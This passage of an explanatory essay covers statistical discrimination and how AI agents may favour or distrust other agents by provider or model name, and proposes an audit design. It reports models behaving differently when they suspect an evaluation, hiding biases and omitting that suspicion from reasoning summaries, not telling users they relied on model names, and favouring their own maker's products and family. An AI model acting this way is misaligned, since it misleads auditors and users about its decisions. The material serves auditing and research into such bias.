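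A judge can escape the trap by allowing for its uncertainty. One common rule rates each option by the most favourable estimate that the evidence still reasonably allows. After one failure in one job, the purchasing agent can't rule out at the usual 5% level that the group succeeds 95% of the time, so it tries the group again. It would drop the group if the first two jobs both failed, which has a probability of 1%, or after a rarer run of bad luck later.

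*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) applied a rule of this type to applicants for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a large company. The paper compared the rule with the company's recruiters and with an algorithm that picked the applicants with the best predicted outcomes. That algorithm also learned from its results, but it gave no weight to learning when selecting applicants.

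| Who chose the interviewees | Black and Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Algorithm without exploration | 4.2% | 32% |
| Algorithm with exploration | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring algorithm's hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the other algorithm's, but both did far better than the recruiters. The algorithms' rates are estimates, since nobody knows how applicants the company never interviewed would have fared. An earlier version of *Hiring as Exploration* also reports that exploring algorithms were better at learning about simulated changes in applicants' quality over time. That advantage could matter to clients whose beliefs about a provider are out of date.

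A client may still not want to try an unfamiliar translator, because it bears the risk while later clients share the information. Komiyama and Noda therefore propose a subsidy for hiring from groups with little data, which ends once firms have enough data to keep learning without it. They also examine the Rooney Rule, which requires American football teams to interview minority candidates for senior posts. In their model the rule prevents a group from being underestimated forever, but it sometimes takes an interview from a better majority candidate, so they favour using it temporarily. A marketplace could similarly require, or pay for, a test page from at least one translator on a little-known model. This would risk much less than giving that translator the whole contract.

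### Too few categories

Someone with good evidence about other people may still store it too crudely to use it. *A Categorical Model of Cognition and Biased Decision Making* (Fryer and Jackson, 2008) builds on psychological research into how people sort their experiences. The decision-maker in its model has fewer categories than there are types of people. They sort past encounters so that the members of each category are as alike as possible, then treat each new person as the average member of the best-fitting category.

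Their main example applies directly to translators. Suppose the purchasing agent has dealt with 90 translators on the famous company's model and 10 on little-known ones, and half of each group were careful. That makes four types of translator, but the agent keeps only three categories, so two types must share a category. Provider and care each count as 0 or 1, and the agent chooses the categories that minimize the total distance between the translators and their category averages.

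| Types that share a category | Total distance from the average |
|---|---|
| Careful and careless, little-known models | 10 × 0.5 = 5 |
| Careless, both kinds of model | 45 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.9 = 9 |
| Careful, both kinds of model | 45 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.9 = 9 |
| Careful and careless, famous model | 90 × 0.5 = 45 |

The best solution is to put all the translators on little-known models in one category, because there are so few of them. The agent then distinguishes careful from careless translators on the famous model, but gives every translator on a little-known model a 50% chance of being careful, even when it has clear evidence that a particular one is careful. In the signal-extraction formula, by contrast, perfect evidence about an individual overrides the group average. Fryer and Jackson add that careful members of the rare group get less reward for their care, so fewer may bother, which can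 start a loop like Coate and Loury's.

More experience doesn't necessarily help. If the agent meets ten times as many translators in the same proportions, the best categories stay the same. Fryer and Jackson construct a case in which a judge predicts a group less accurately after meeting more of its members. But the bias isn't inevitable. With only two categories, the agent in this example would do best to sort the translators by care and ignore the provider. It would also stop lumping the little-known translators together if differences in care counted more than 1.8 times as much as differences in provider.

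Fryer and Jackson support their model with research on how people recognise faces. In one study, white basketball fans recognised black faces as well as black participants did, while white participants who didn't follow basketball did worse. Nobody has tested whether AI agents form categories this way. An agent that can consult its full records doesn't need to compress them, but an agent with a short memory file might keep detailed notes on two big providers and a single line on "others". Its developer could prevent this by having it store a separate record for each translator, or at least sort its notes by the quality of the work.

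### Many judges, one model

All these loops do more harm when clients make the same mistake together. Suppose five clients each start their own record of the little-known group and follow the rule of stopping below 80%. The chance that all five drop the group within their first four jobs is 0.34⁵, or about 0.5%. If they all follow one shared record, the chance is 34%. The average number of clients who drop the group early is the same in both cases, but with a shared record the group's translators may lose every client at once.

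Sharing records also has an advantage, because a common record grows faster. Komiyama and Noda expect underestimation to worsen if firms share only part of their information. The danger in the example is that all the clients stop on the same thin evidence.

Clients that share no records can still make the same mistake if their agents run on the same model. Each agent starts with the associations the model learned in training, including any about a provider's name. If the model underrates B's provider, an importer in Rotterdam and another in Sydney may both reject B for the same bad reason. Different instructions and random variation in the model's answers would weaken the correlation but not necessarily remove it.

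Coate and Loury assumed for simplicity that all employers hold the same beliefs, and left open whether a stereotype would survive if employers started with different ones. For agents that run on the same model, the assumption may be close to the truth. If a few clients used judges that rated the little-known group more favorably, the effect would depend on the cost of care. Developers whose care costs $500 would still need five in six clients to reward a pass, while those whose care costs $100 would need only one in six.

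Agents are less likely to share biases that they pick up from their own experience. In Wu and colleagues' game, separate runs of the same model usually matched groups with jobs in different ways. On a scale from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for completely different ones, the models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 0.30 when it answered without reasoning first. Copies of a model with separate histories could therefore make different mistakes, so a translator wrongly rejected by some copies could still get work from others, but a shared memory would remove that protection.

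Nobody has measured how often multiple deployed agents wrongly reject the same unfamiliar agent. Using judges from several providers should reduce this risk if their errors differ, but models trained on much the same text may have learned the same opinion of a little-known company.

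## How can one test whether an agent relies on a proxy?

An employer suspected of discrimination knows more about each applicant than the economists studying it do. If it interviews fewer people from one group, the reason may be something in the applications that the economists never saw. A correspondence audit avoids this problem. The economists write applications for invented applicants and assign the group label at random, so any difference in the replies beyond chance comes from the label.

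Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*) sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most employers received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. In each pair, one résumé had a name common among African-Americans, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other had a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with black-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience.

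Bertrand and Mullainathan took the names from birth records, but they also asked 30 people about each one. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively African-American in the records but which many people don't recognise as such.

To find out which companies discriminate, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 84,000 applications to 108 large companies, with up to 125 entry-level jobs per company and eight applications per job. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, from about 25% to 23%. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was close to zero because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An audit that averages over several AI models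 could miss opposite biases in the same way.

### How identical applications can mislead

James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that even a perfectly run correspondence audit can give a misleading result. Identical applications leave out much that matters to employers, who may believe that the missing information varies more in one group than in the other. Neumark (2012) explains in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* how this belief can create a gap in callback rates between the groups or hide one.

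Suppose the purchasing agent hires any translator whose quality it judges to be at least 70, and identical descriptions of translators from A's group and B's suggest a quality of 60. The agent's guesses about everything else average zero for both groups, but their standard deviation is 10 points for A's group and 20 for B's. It will hire 16% of A's group and 31% of B's. If the descriptions suggest a quality of 80, it will hire 84% and 69%. The agent applies the same cut-off and expects the same average quality for both groups, but an auditor would report a bias in favour of B's group after testing only weak descriptions and a bias against it after testing only strong ones. If the descriptions suggest exactly 70, the agent will hire half of each group and the auditor will find no gap.

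Neumark solves this by varying the quality of the applications. When guesses about a group are widely spread, a better description changes fewer decisions, so the auditor can estimate the spread from how strongly decisions respond to quality. The auditor can then find the quality at which the agent accepts half of each group, where the spread has no effect. In this example, that quality is 70 for both groups. If it were 70 for A's group and 75 for B's, B's group would need 5 more points to reach the same acceptance rate because of its label. The method assumes that guesses are normally distributed and that a better description means the same improvement in both groups.

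Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés varied in quality, so Neumark could apply the correction to their data. The ordinary estimate put the penalty for a black-sounding name at about 3 percentage points. After he removed the effect of unequal spread, the penalty was 5 to 9 points, though he couldn't rule out that the spreads were equal. The correction often weakens the evidence instead. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied it to the ten studies with suitable data. The housing findings held up, but just over half of the labour market estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

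The objection matters less if the question is only whether an agent uses a label. If the auditor changed only the label, a gap shows that it affected the decision, whether through expected quality, spread or taste. But an audit at a single level of quality can't show that the label never matters.

### Judging decisions by their results

An auditor who can't invent applicants and has only a log of past decisions can use an outcome test, proposed by Becker, which compares how well the accepted members of each group turned out. If the translators that the purchasing agent hired from the little-known group did better work than those it hired from the famous group, the agent may have held the little-known group to a higher standard.

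Average success rates can mislead, because only the cases that barely met a decision-maker's standard reveal what that standard was. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an example with police searches. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, so they find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of black drivers. The outcome test would suggest that they search black drivers on weaker grounds, although they apply the same standard to everyone. No driver's chance is close to 10%, so the success rates don't show where the cut-off is.

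Comparing acceptance rates has a different weakness, since one group may be better than the other. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, prove that comparing both acceptance rates and outcomes is more reliable than comparing either alone. If a decision-maker accepts one group less often than another, and the members it accepts from that group do better, then it held that group to a higher standard. The proof requires that the group's share of candidates steadily rises or falls as the predicted chance of success increases.

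This condition can fail when good and bad candidates are easier to tell apart in one group. In Gaebler and Goel's counterexample, a bank lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It lends to 50% of one group, of whom 62% repay, and to 38% of the other, of whom 67% repay. The combined test wrongly finds discrimination against the second group. The test might make the same mistake with an agent that is better at judging one model family's work than another's.

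Looking directly at the borderline cases would be better. Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, compares people from different groups about whom the decision-maker was equally undecided. He counts any departure from accurate statistical discrimination as bias, whether it comes from mistaken beliefs or from tastes. The auditor also has to know what the decision-maker was trying to achieve, because a purchasing agent that cares about speed could accept slightly worse translations from a faster group without being biased.

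Borderline cases are hard to find in an employer's records, but an auditor can create them for a software agent. The auditor can rerun the same decision with slightly better or worse evidence until the agent's answer changes. In a simulation, the auditor can also let the rejected translators do the work to see what the agent missed.

### An audit for agents

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the purchasing agent judges translators by their model's provider. The auditor presents each translator's card and sample translation, unchanged, under four conditions.

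| Condition | Provider on the card | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| True label | The provider whose model wrote the sample | How the agent decides when name and writing agree |
| False label | A different real provider | The effect of the name when the writing stays the same |
| No label | None | Whether a name helps or hurts, and whether the writing alone makes a difference |
| Invented label | A company that doesn't exist | How the agent treats a name it can't know |

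The test needs a false label as well as a true one because a model may have a recognisable style. If the agent prefers model A's text under its true label, it may be reacting to the name or to the prose, and swapping the names separates the two effects.

The audit could then proceed as follows:

1. Choose a decision that agents really make, such as whether to hire a translator or accept another agent's review of their code. Prepare cases across the range of quality that the agent would meet in practice.
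2. Show every case under all four conditions and change nothing else. Use several names of each kind, so that the result doesn't depend on one name. Kline and colleagues had about 500 full names for each combination of race and gender.
3. Check in separate sessions that the model recognises the real names and doesn't recognise the invented ones. Ask what else it associates with them, because a company's name may also suggest a country or a price.
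4. Rotate the positions. If an agent picks the first card 80% of the time and A always comes first, the agent will seem to prefer A.
5. Give the choice a real cost, for example by making the agent pay from a limited budget that it needs for later tasks. A preference that costs nothing to express may not survive a price.
6. Repeat the audit with different wordings of the task and in several languages. A gap that appears with only one wording may be a reaction to that wording.
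7. Record prices, extra checks and written judgements as well as the final choice, because a log of actions can miss some kinds of bias.
8. Decide on the main comparison and the number of cases in advance, and correct for the number of comparisons.

The last step matters because the number of comparisons in an audit grows quickly. With 20 models and five labels there are 100 comparisons, and about five of them would pass the usual 5% test even if labels had no effect. Dividing the 5% threshold by 100 prevents this but makes real effects harder to detect. Kline and colleagues instead limited the expected share of false alarms among the companies they flagged to 5%. They flagged 23 companies for discriminating against Black applicants, so about one of these at most should be a mistake.

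### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose the agent hires about half of all translators, and the auditor wants to detect a difference of 5 percentage points between two labels. If each case appears under only one label, the number of cases per label is

*n* = 2 × *p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *p* is the hiring rate and *d* the difference. The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.05, the audit needs about 1,570 cases per label, or 3,140 decisions.

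The cases must be independent. If the auditor runs 157 cases ten times each, and half of the variation in the answers comes from differences between cases, the 1,570 answers give about as much information as 285 independent ones. Repeating a single case 1,570 times would show precisely how the agent treats that case but very little about how it treats others.

Pairing greatly reduces the number of decisions an audit needs. The auditor shows the agent every case under both labels and counts only the cases where the decision changes. Suppose the agent hires the translator only under the famous name in 7.5% of cases and only under the little-known name in 2.5%. The difference is again 5 points, but the auditor needs only about 310 cases, or 620 decisions. Most of the variation in the first design came from differences between good and bad translations, and these cancel out when the same translation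 appears under both labels. Pairing would not reduce the number of decisions needed if the agent decided at random each time.

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, for example, employers treated applicants with white-sounding and black-sounding names alike for 88% of the advertisements, usually by calling nobody. The evidence came from the other 12%, where 111 employers favoured white-sounding names and 46 favoured black-sounding ones.

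An audit that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the label has no effect. The auditor should first decide which differences are too small to matter, and then test whether the data rule out anything larger. A common rule is that the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely inside that range. If the agent hired half of the translators under each label, with 1,570 independent cases per label, the interval would run from −2.9 to +2.9 points. That rules out a 5-point effect but not a 2-point one. If the label has no effect, the unpaired audit would need about 10,700 cases per label for an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point effect.

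### From a gap to its cause

After finding a gap, the auditor can use Bohren and colleagues' method to look for its cause. If the gap remains however much the agent learns about each translator, that suggests taste. A mistaken belief is more likely if the gap changes when the agent learns the true base rates.

Those rates have to apply to the task in question, so for real providers the auditor would need to measure them. It is easier to invent two providers, decide how often each one's translators do sound work, and let the agent learn from a record of past jobs. This test shows how the agent handles information about groups, but it does not measure the effect of any opinions about real companies that the model acquired in training.

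More evidence about an applicant also differs from more favorable evidence. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for black-sounding ones. The gap grew from 2.3 to 4.1 percentage points. This doesn't prove a taste for discrimination, because employers who considered black applicants' credentials less reliable would also have given them less weight. An auditor who wants to separate taste from belief should therefore add test pages without changing the translator's average score.

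### What models say about trust and what they do

Asking an agent whom it trusts would take much less work. *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the answers would be informative. In each conversation, two copies of the same model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3) talked to each other. The researchers tried 24 ways of building trust, including small talk, a scripted friendly exchange and an instruction that described the partner as a long-time collaborator.

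They then measured trust in three ways. The first was an 18-question questionnaire that psychologists use for close relationships, with questions such as whether the partner was dependable. In investment games, the model decided how much of $10, $1,000 or $100,000 to give a partner, who would receive a multiple of that amount and could return some. In the persuasion test, the partner argued against the model's usual answer to a contested question. The argument was the same regardless of what had happened between them earlier, so any change in its success came from the relationship.

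Small talk raised the success of persuasion on contested yes-or-no questions by 16 to 18 points on average. Its effect on investments from the $100,000 budget ranged from a 10-point fall to a 6-point rise, depending on the kind of small talk. Across all 24 approaches, Buyl and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between the two sets of persuasion questions. The correlation between the questionnaire's score for faith in the partner and investment from the $1,000 budget was −0.54, so the approaches that most increased a model's stated faith tended to increase its investment the least.

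With only 24 approaches, a correlation weaker than about 0.4 is hard to distinguish from zero, and most correlations between different kinds of measure were weaker than that. The study is therefore a good reason not to substitute a questionnaire for observing behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the two are generally negatively correlated. It also tested older models and did not vary the partner's provider, so it provides no evidence either way about provider bias.

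An auditor can't rely on an agent's assurance that it ignores the provider, and needs to test its decisions. To test its beliefs about base rates, the auditor could ask how many translators in a group are reliable and also have the agent bet on whether the next one will be. The stakes also need to be realistic. Without any attempt to build trust, one of the three models invested 58% of a $10 budget but 33% of a $100,000 budget.

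### When the agent suspects a test

The employers in the résumé experiments didn't know anyone was testing them. Kline and colleagues waited a day or two between pairs of applications to avoid detection. An AI agent may be more likely to notice a test, especially if one prompt contains two identical cards with different company names.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recognise evaluations, notes that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. For bias, the first seems the greater concern. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values distorted their answers, then repeated the experiment with a sentence announcing an evaluation at the start of each prompt. The sentence greatly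 reduced the bias of almost all the models. A purchasing agent that suspects an audit might likewise hide a preference for famous providers that would affect its choices in real use.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites less worrying evidence from Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when their output mentions that they are being tested. The two results are compatible, because a user's announcement of a test may influence a model more than a passing suggestion of one in its own output.

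Discarding the runs in which the agent mentions a test may not remove every run in which it suspects one. Most models in *Value Leakage* showed little sign of suspicion, but the summaries of reasoning that companies release can omit it. For Claude Opus 4.8, the full reasoning contained more signs than the summaries. A model may also distinguish tests from ordinary use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found internal signals in all of them that helped to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones.

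An auditor can still make the agent less likely to suspect a test. It can show the two versions of a case in separate sessions and compare the choices afterwards, so an agent with no memory shared between sessions never sees both. It can also place the choice within a longer purchasing job. To estimate how much suspicion matters, the auditor can add a condition that tells the agent it is being tested. If the gap between the two versions shrinks in that condition, the ordinary audit may have understated the bias too, and a finding of no bias deserves little confidence. The auditor should then also examine decisions from real use, where the combined test of acceptance and success rates is available even though nobody controlled the labels.

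## Do agents treat other agents differently by provider or model name?

The most direct test so far is a 2026 code-review experiment. It kept the work the same and changed only the name attached to it, as the audit described above did. Like the purchasing agent, the models had to decide whether to rely on another agent's work without checking it.

### The same code under different names

The reviewers were gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, Gemma 4 31B from Google and Qwen3.6-27B from the Chinese company Alibaba. All three have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. In each case, the reviewer saw 26 to 45 lines of Python code and a line naming the model that had submitted the code. The reviewer could merge the code into the project immediately or test it first.

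A test took three minutes and merging a bug lost two hours, 40 times as long, so merging without a test made sense only if the chance of a bug was below 2.5%. The experiment used 63 pieces of code, each in a clean and a buggy version that differed only in the bug. Half of the versions were therefore buggy, so a reviewer that couldn't tell them apart should have tested everything.

The experimenter measured the probability each reviewer gave to merging, averaged over clean and buggy code. The names included real models, three invented ones and the phrase "an external assistant". Some code carried no name. When asked afterwards who had submitted the code, reviewers answered correctly 99.8% of the time.

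Naming any author made gpt-oss less likely to merge the code. "An external assistant" lowered the probability most, by 20 percentage points. That phrase has no reputation, so part of the effect must be a reaction to any sign that someone else wrote the code. Among real names, OpenAI's had the smallest effect and Gemma's the largest, changing 34 of 126 decisions from merging to testing.

Qwen reacted in the opposite way. Without a name, it put the probability of merging at 16% for clean code and 9% for buggy code. An invented name raised the average by 8 percentage points, and "Claude Opus 4.6" raised it by 19. Every Anthropic name scored higher than every Alibaba name, and Qwen's own family came last. Qwen's training data ended before Claude Opus 4.6 existed, so it probably relied on the family name as a coarse proxy.

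If the extra 19 points were spread equally across clean and buggy code, the Claude name would set the project back about 11 minutes for each piece of code. Merging a random piece sets the project back an hour on average, 57 minutes more than testing it.

The effects also depended on the language of the instructions. The experimenter translated the instructions into Polish and Chinese but left the code and the line with the name unchanged. The table shows how many percentage points Qwen's probability of merging rose in each comparison.

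| Comparison | English | Polish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name, against no name | +7.7 | −2.1 | −3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, against no name | +18.9 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| Qwen's own family, against other models | −5.6 | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| American models, against Chinese models | +2.7 | −1.2 | −3.9 |

Auditing Qwen in only one language would be misleading, because it favored unfamiliar names in English but disfavored them in Polish. Only the Claude name's advantage appeared in all three languages, and its size varied sixfold.

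No reviewer consistently favoured models from its own country. In English, Qwen leaned slightly towards American names, and Gemma's slight lean towards Chinese names was no larger than the differences between invented names. When the instructions were in Chinese, Qwen favoured Chinese models by about 4 points. But how this preference differed between Chinese and Polish instructions depended on whether the name appeared as a tag or in a sentence, so it doesn't look stable.

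The reviewers also did not agree on which providers to trust. Each reviewer's ranking was fairly stable, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.96 between two halves of the data. In English, the correlations between different reviewers' rankings ranged from −0.25 to 0.15, and none was distinguishable from zero. Gemma, for example, ranked the French company Mistral first and Google in the middle, while gpt-oss ranked both near the bottom. This is better for a translator than a prejudice shared by all clients, because some clients may still trust a provider that others distrust.

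The reviewers agreed more about invented names, which all three ranked below eight real providers. This suggests that B's little-known provider would start at some disadvantage. The disadvantage may be small, since in English Qwen scored the other real models it recognised only about 2 points higher on average than invented ones.

This experiment shows that a name can change whether a model relies on another's work, but it is weak evidence about how much names matter to the best current agents. It included none of the leading closed models. The reviewers answered with their reasoning switched off, so they had little chance to examine the code before deciding, and the costs existed only in the instructions. A single model wrote all the code. One person ran the experiment in less than 17 working hours, checking only 10 of the 63 items by hand and leaving the rest to an AI agent.

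### Being kind to an agent and trusting it

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) put five models, including leading closed ones, into seven work settings and measured whether they acted considerately towards another model, for example by comforting it or giving up resources for it. Acting considerately towards an agent is different from trusting it. A purchasing agent might be generous to a struggling translation agent and still refuse to show it the price list.

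Averaged over the settings, the rate at which a model acted considerately differed by up to 13 percentage points between its own family and other families. Claude Opus 4.8 acted considerately in 48% of cases towards Claude models and in 36% towards others. Gemini 3.1 Pro also acted considerately more often towards its own family, while Grok 4.3 did so less often towards Grok models.

These comparisons used live models with truthful names, so a difference could come from the other agent's conduct rather than its name. In a setting where agents could ask for a share of computing time, Grok asked in only 23% of runs, while the other models asked in at least 86%. The others may have treated Grok differently because it rarely asked.

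Cassel and colleagues tested how Claude responds to another agent's name separately from its conduct. Claude and another agent bought supplies for the same department. Claude had a budget of $12,382 and a shopping list that cost $12,245. The other agent had no money and needed $1,987 for its list, so Claude could help only by leaving at least one of its own items unbought. Across 320 sessions, they varied both the model that ran the other agent and the name that Claude saw. The table shows how often Claude paid.

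| Model that ran the other agent | Name shown: Claude Opus 4.8 | Name shown: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 26.3% |

Overall, Claude paid 55.0% of agents with the Claude name and 20.6% of those with the GPT name. The actual model made almost no difference, as Claude paid 36.9% of real Claude agents and 38.8% of real GPT agents. Claude rated the competence of both models at about 75 out of 100, so perceived competence doesn't explain the gap. Claude usually didn't mention identity in its explanations. It mostly wrote about efficiency when it paid agents with the Claude name, and about concentrating on its own task when it chose not to pay agents with other names.

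The preference is strong in Claude but far from universal. When Cassel and colleagues ran the purchasing test with all five models and truthful names, agents paid another copy of the same model in 13.5% of sessions and a different model in 11.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a similar test, agents could share capacity for running software tests. Claude Opus 4.8 shared it with its own copies in 75% of sessions and with other models in 26%. Across all five models, the figures were 83% and 80%.

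### Names on texts

An agent that chooses a translator based on a sample translation also has to judge text. If the author's name changes that judgement, it can change who gets the job, even though judging a text isn't the same as trusting its author.

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 write ten short blog posts each. All three models then judged all 30 posts without labels, with true labels and with two sets of swapped labels. Claude gave its own posts 47% of its best-post votes when they were unlabeled, 60% when they were labeled as Claude's and 18% when they were labeled as Gemini's.

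A simple preference for one's own model family can't explain all of these results. The Claude label also helped with the other judges. When ChatGPT's posts carried it, Gemini gave them 61% of its votes. Under true labels, Gemini gave its own posts only 11%.

The results are tentative, partly because the paper covered only ten topics. It also gives two incompatible figures, 45.3% and 12.0%, for Gemini's votes for its own unlabelled posts, so it is unclear how much the Gemini label reduced those votes. Labels had a much smaller effect when the judges scored coherence, informativeness and conciseness separately, changing scores by at most 12 points out of 100.

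A test with more repetitions found much smaller average effects in newer models. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) gave four of his own texts filenames such as "Document_from_Claude". GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored each text from 0 to 10, 152 times under each of six names. On average, using a model's own family name instead of a rival's changed its score by −0.04 points for GPT, −0.10 for Claude and +0.05 for Gemini.

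Some individual texts showed larger effects than these averages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored an answer to an economics exam question 0.75 points higher under its own name than under its rivals' names, but scored an extract from a popular book 0.56 points lower. All the scores in the experiment lay between 2.5 and 6.8, so such differences could decide a close contest. How the model receives the text may also matter. In a small extra check on the exam answer, the Claude name raised the score Claude gave from 3.56 to 4.25 when the text was part of the prompt, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when Claude opened the text as an uploaded file in a different software setup.

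Popov then repeated the test on 90 texts that the three models had written. Gemini scored its own texts 0.16 points higher when they carried its name than when they carried a rival's. For GPT the difference was 0.02, and for Claude it was no larger than chance would produce. All three scored texts slightly more than 0.1 points higher under human names than under model names. The two studies used different models, texts and labels, so they don't show that label bias has shrunk over time.

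Agents that handle files may notice model names in them even when nobody points them out. In an experiment in *Value Leakage*, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex opened a spreadsheet and chose the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all the answers, and the experimenters shuffled the model names beside them. Both agents more often chose answers labeled with the name of a more capable model. They could be using the model's reputation as a shortcut.

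Each agent also preferred names from its own company, though less strongly. On questions about mathematical proofs, where random choice would give each name 25%, Claude Code chose answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and those labelled GPT-4o in 26%. Codex treated these two names equally on the proofs but favoured GPT-4o on general questions. The agents' own ratings of the models' abilities didn't account for these preferences. In 1,000 runs, neither agent told the user that it had used the names.

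### Choosing the maker's own products

Agents also choose which models and services to build into software. *The Quiet Bundling* tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex across roughly 3,600 decisions. In the first experiment, which resembled the code review, each agent graded 25 pieces of code that the experimenters had randomly attributed to Claude, Codex or a human, or left unattributed. Neither meaningfully favoured its own company's name.

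The results changed when the agents chose products. In the second experiment, each agent had to add a feature that called an AI model, and it could use any company's software kit. Claude Code chose Anthropic's kit more than 80% of the time, and Codex almost always chose OpenAI's. In the third, the agents appointed a model to judge matters such as contract disputes and patent examinations. When they could name any model, both nearly always appointed their own.

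The experimenters then told the agents that a competitor was better. Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code didn't. To find out why, the experimenters gave the same tasks to the same Claude model through its API, without the Claude Code software.

| Choice by Claude Opus 4.6 after it read that a competitor was better | In Claude Code | Without Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's software kit | 88% | 16% |
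| Its own model as judge | 92% | 7% |

Most of the stubbornness came from the surrounding software. Claude Code gives the model an identity and a list of skills, including one for working with Anthropic's models, which Claude mentioned in its reasoning. An audit of the bare model would have missed the preference. The importer's auditor should therefore test the purchasing agent exactly as the importer runs it, including any instructions and tools its vendor added.

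Even without Claude Code, and with no claim about a competitor, Claude chose Anthropic's kit in only 22% of cases and usually picked OpenAI's. This suggests that OpenAI's kit is a common default, perhaps because it appears in so much published code, so Codex may choose it as much for that reason as from a preference for OpenAI. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models sometimes replaced a service in existing code without being asked, and favoured popular code libraries and particular cloud companies, which is different from favouring their own provider.

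### Reputation, identity or similarity

A model might learn biases about providers from its training text, which contains many reviews, rankings and arguments about AI models. This would explain why all three judges in Saraf and colleagues' study, including Gemini, favoured the Claude name and marked down the Gemini name. It would also explain why Qwen rated Claude highly.

Training on descriptions of AI users can change how a model treats strangers. *Social Priors* (2026) compared models trained on prosocial and antisocial descriptions. Each model had $10 and could send some to another player, who would receive three times the amount and could return a share. After prosocial training, a model called OLMo sent an unfamiliar person $3.40 on average, compared with $1.10 after antisocial training. AI agents also received more after prosocial training, but the difference was smaller. Evidence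 about the other player's past behaviour changed the amounts but didn't always remove the difference, so an attitude learned in training may persist even when a model has evidence about an individual.

The code-review experiment fits this explanation poorly. If the reviewers had been trained on much the same text and learned one ranking from it, their preferences should have agreed, but they differed. The reviewers could still have learned different reputations from different text, and a Polish prompt might trigger different associations than an English one. But with those allowances, the explanation fits almost any ranking, which makes it hard to refute. Testing it would require tracing a model's preference to the text that produced it, or changing that text and retraining the model.

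A model might instead favour whichever model it identifies as. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) tested this in 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries. In one task, a model matched positive and negative words with the names of two models. On the ChatGPT website, 90% of GPT-4o's matches favoured GPT over Claude. Through the API, where the model isn't told its name, the figure was 51%, which is about chance.

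When Lehr and colleagues then told the model that it was ChatGPT, it favoured GPT in 91% of matches. When they falsely told it that it was Claude, it favoured GPT in only 0.4%. The preference extended to companies, with GPT-4o favouring OpenAI over Google in 98% of matches when told it was ChatGPT and in 10% when told it was Gemini. Models even came to prefer an invented model, Kingo, when told they were Kingo, which a reputation learned in training could not explain.

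The identity a model was assigned also affected how it rated products. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it rated the safety of a medical chatbot built on GPT at 4.77 out of 7 and one built on Gemini at 4.61. When it was told it was Gemini, it rated them 4.57 and 5.12. Across 24 comparisons of products and job candidates, models favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20. Telling the models to be neutral hardly changed the results, and the paper presents this as evidence against role-play. But a model told that it is Gemini may still be imitating how it expects Gemini to answer. The models were also older, and none had to rely on the product it rated.

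Reputation can outweigh identity, though. Even when told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o associated Google's chief executive with positive words more often than OpenAI's.

A study without any model names gives cleaner evidence that identity matters. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate sets of story ideas chosen from a common list, so there was no writing style to recognise. Each set was labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model". The "own" label raised ratings by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with the "other" label, whoever had really made the selection, and all ten models gave higher ratings under it. When the researchers repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.2 out of 10 but slightly lowered the feasibility score.

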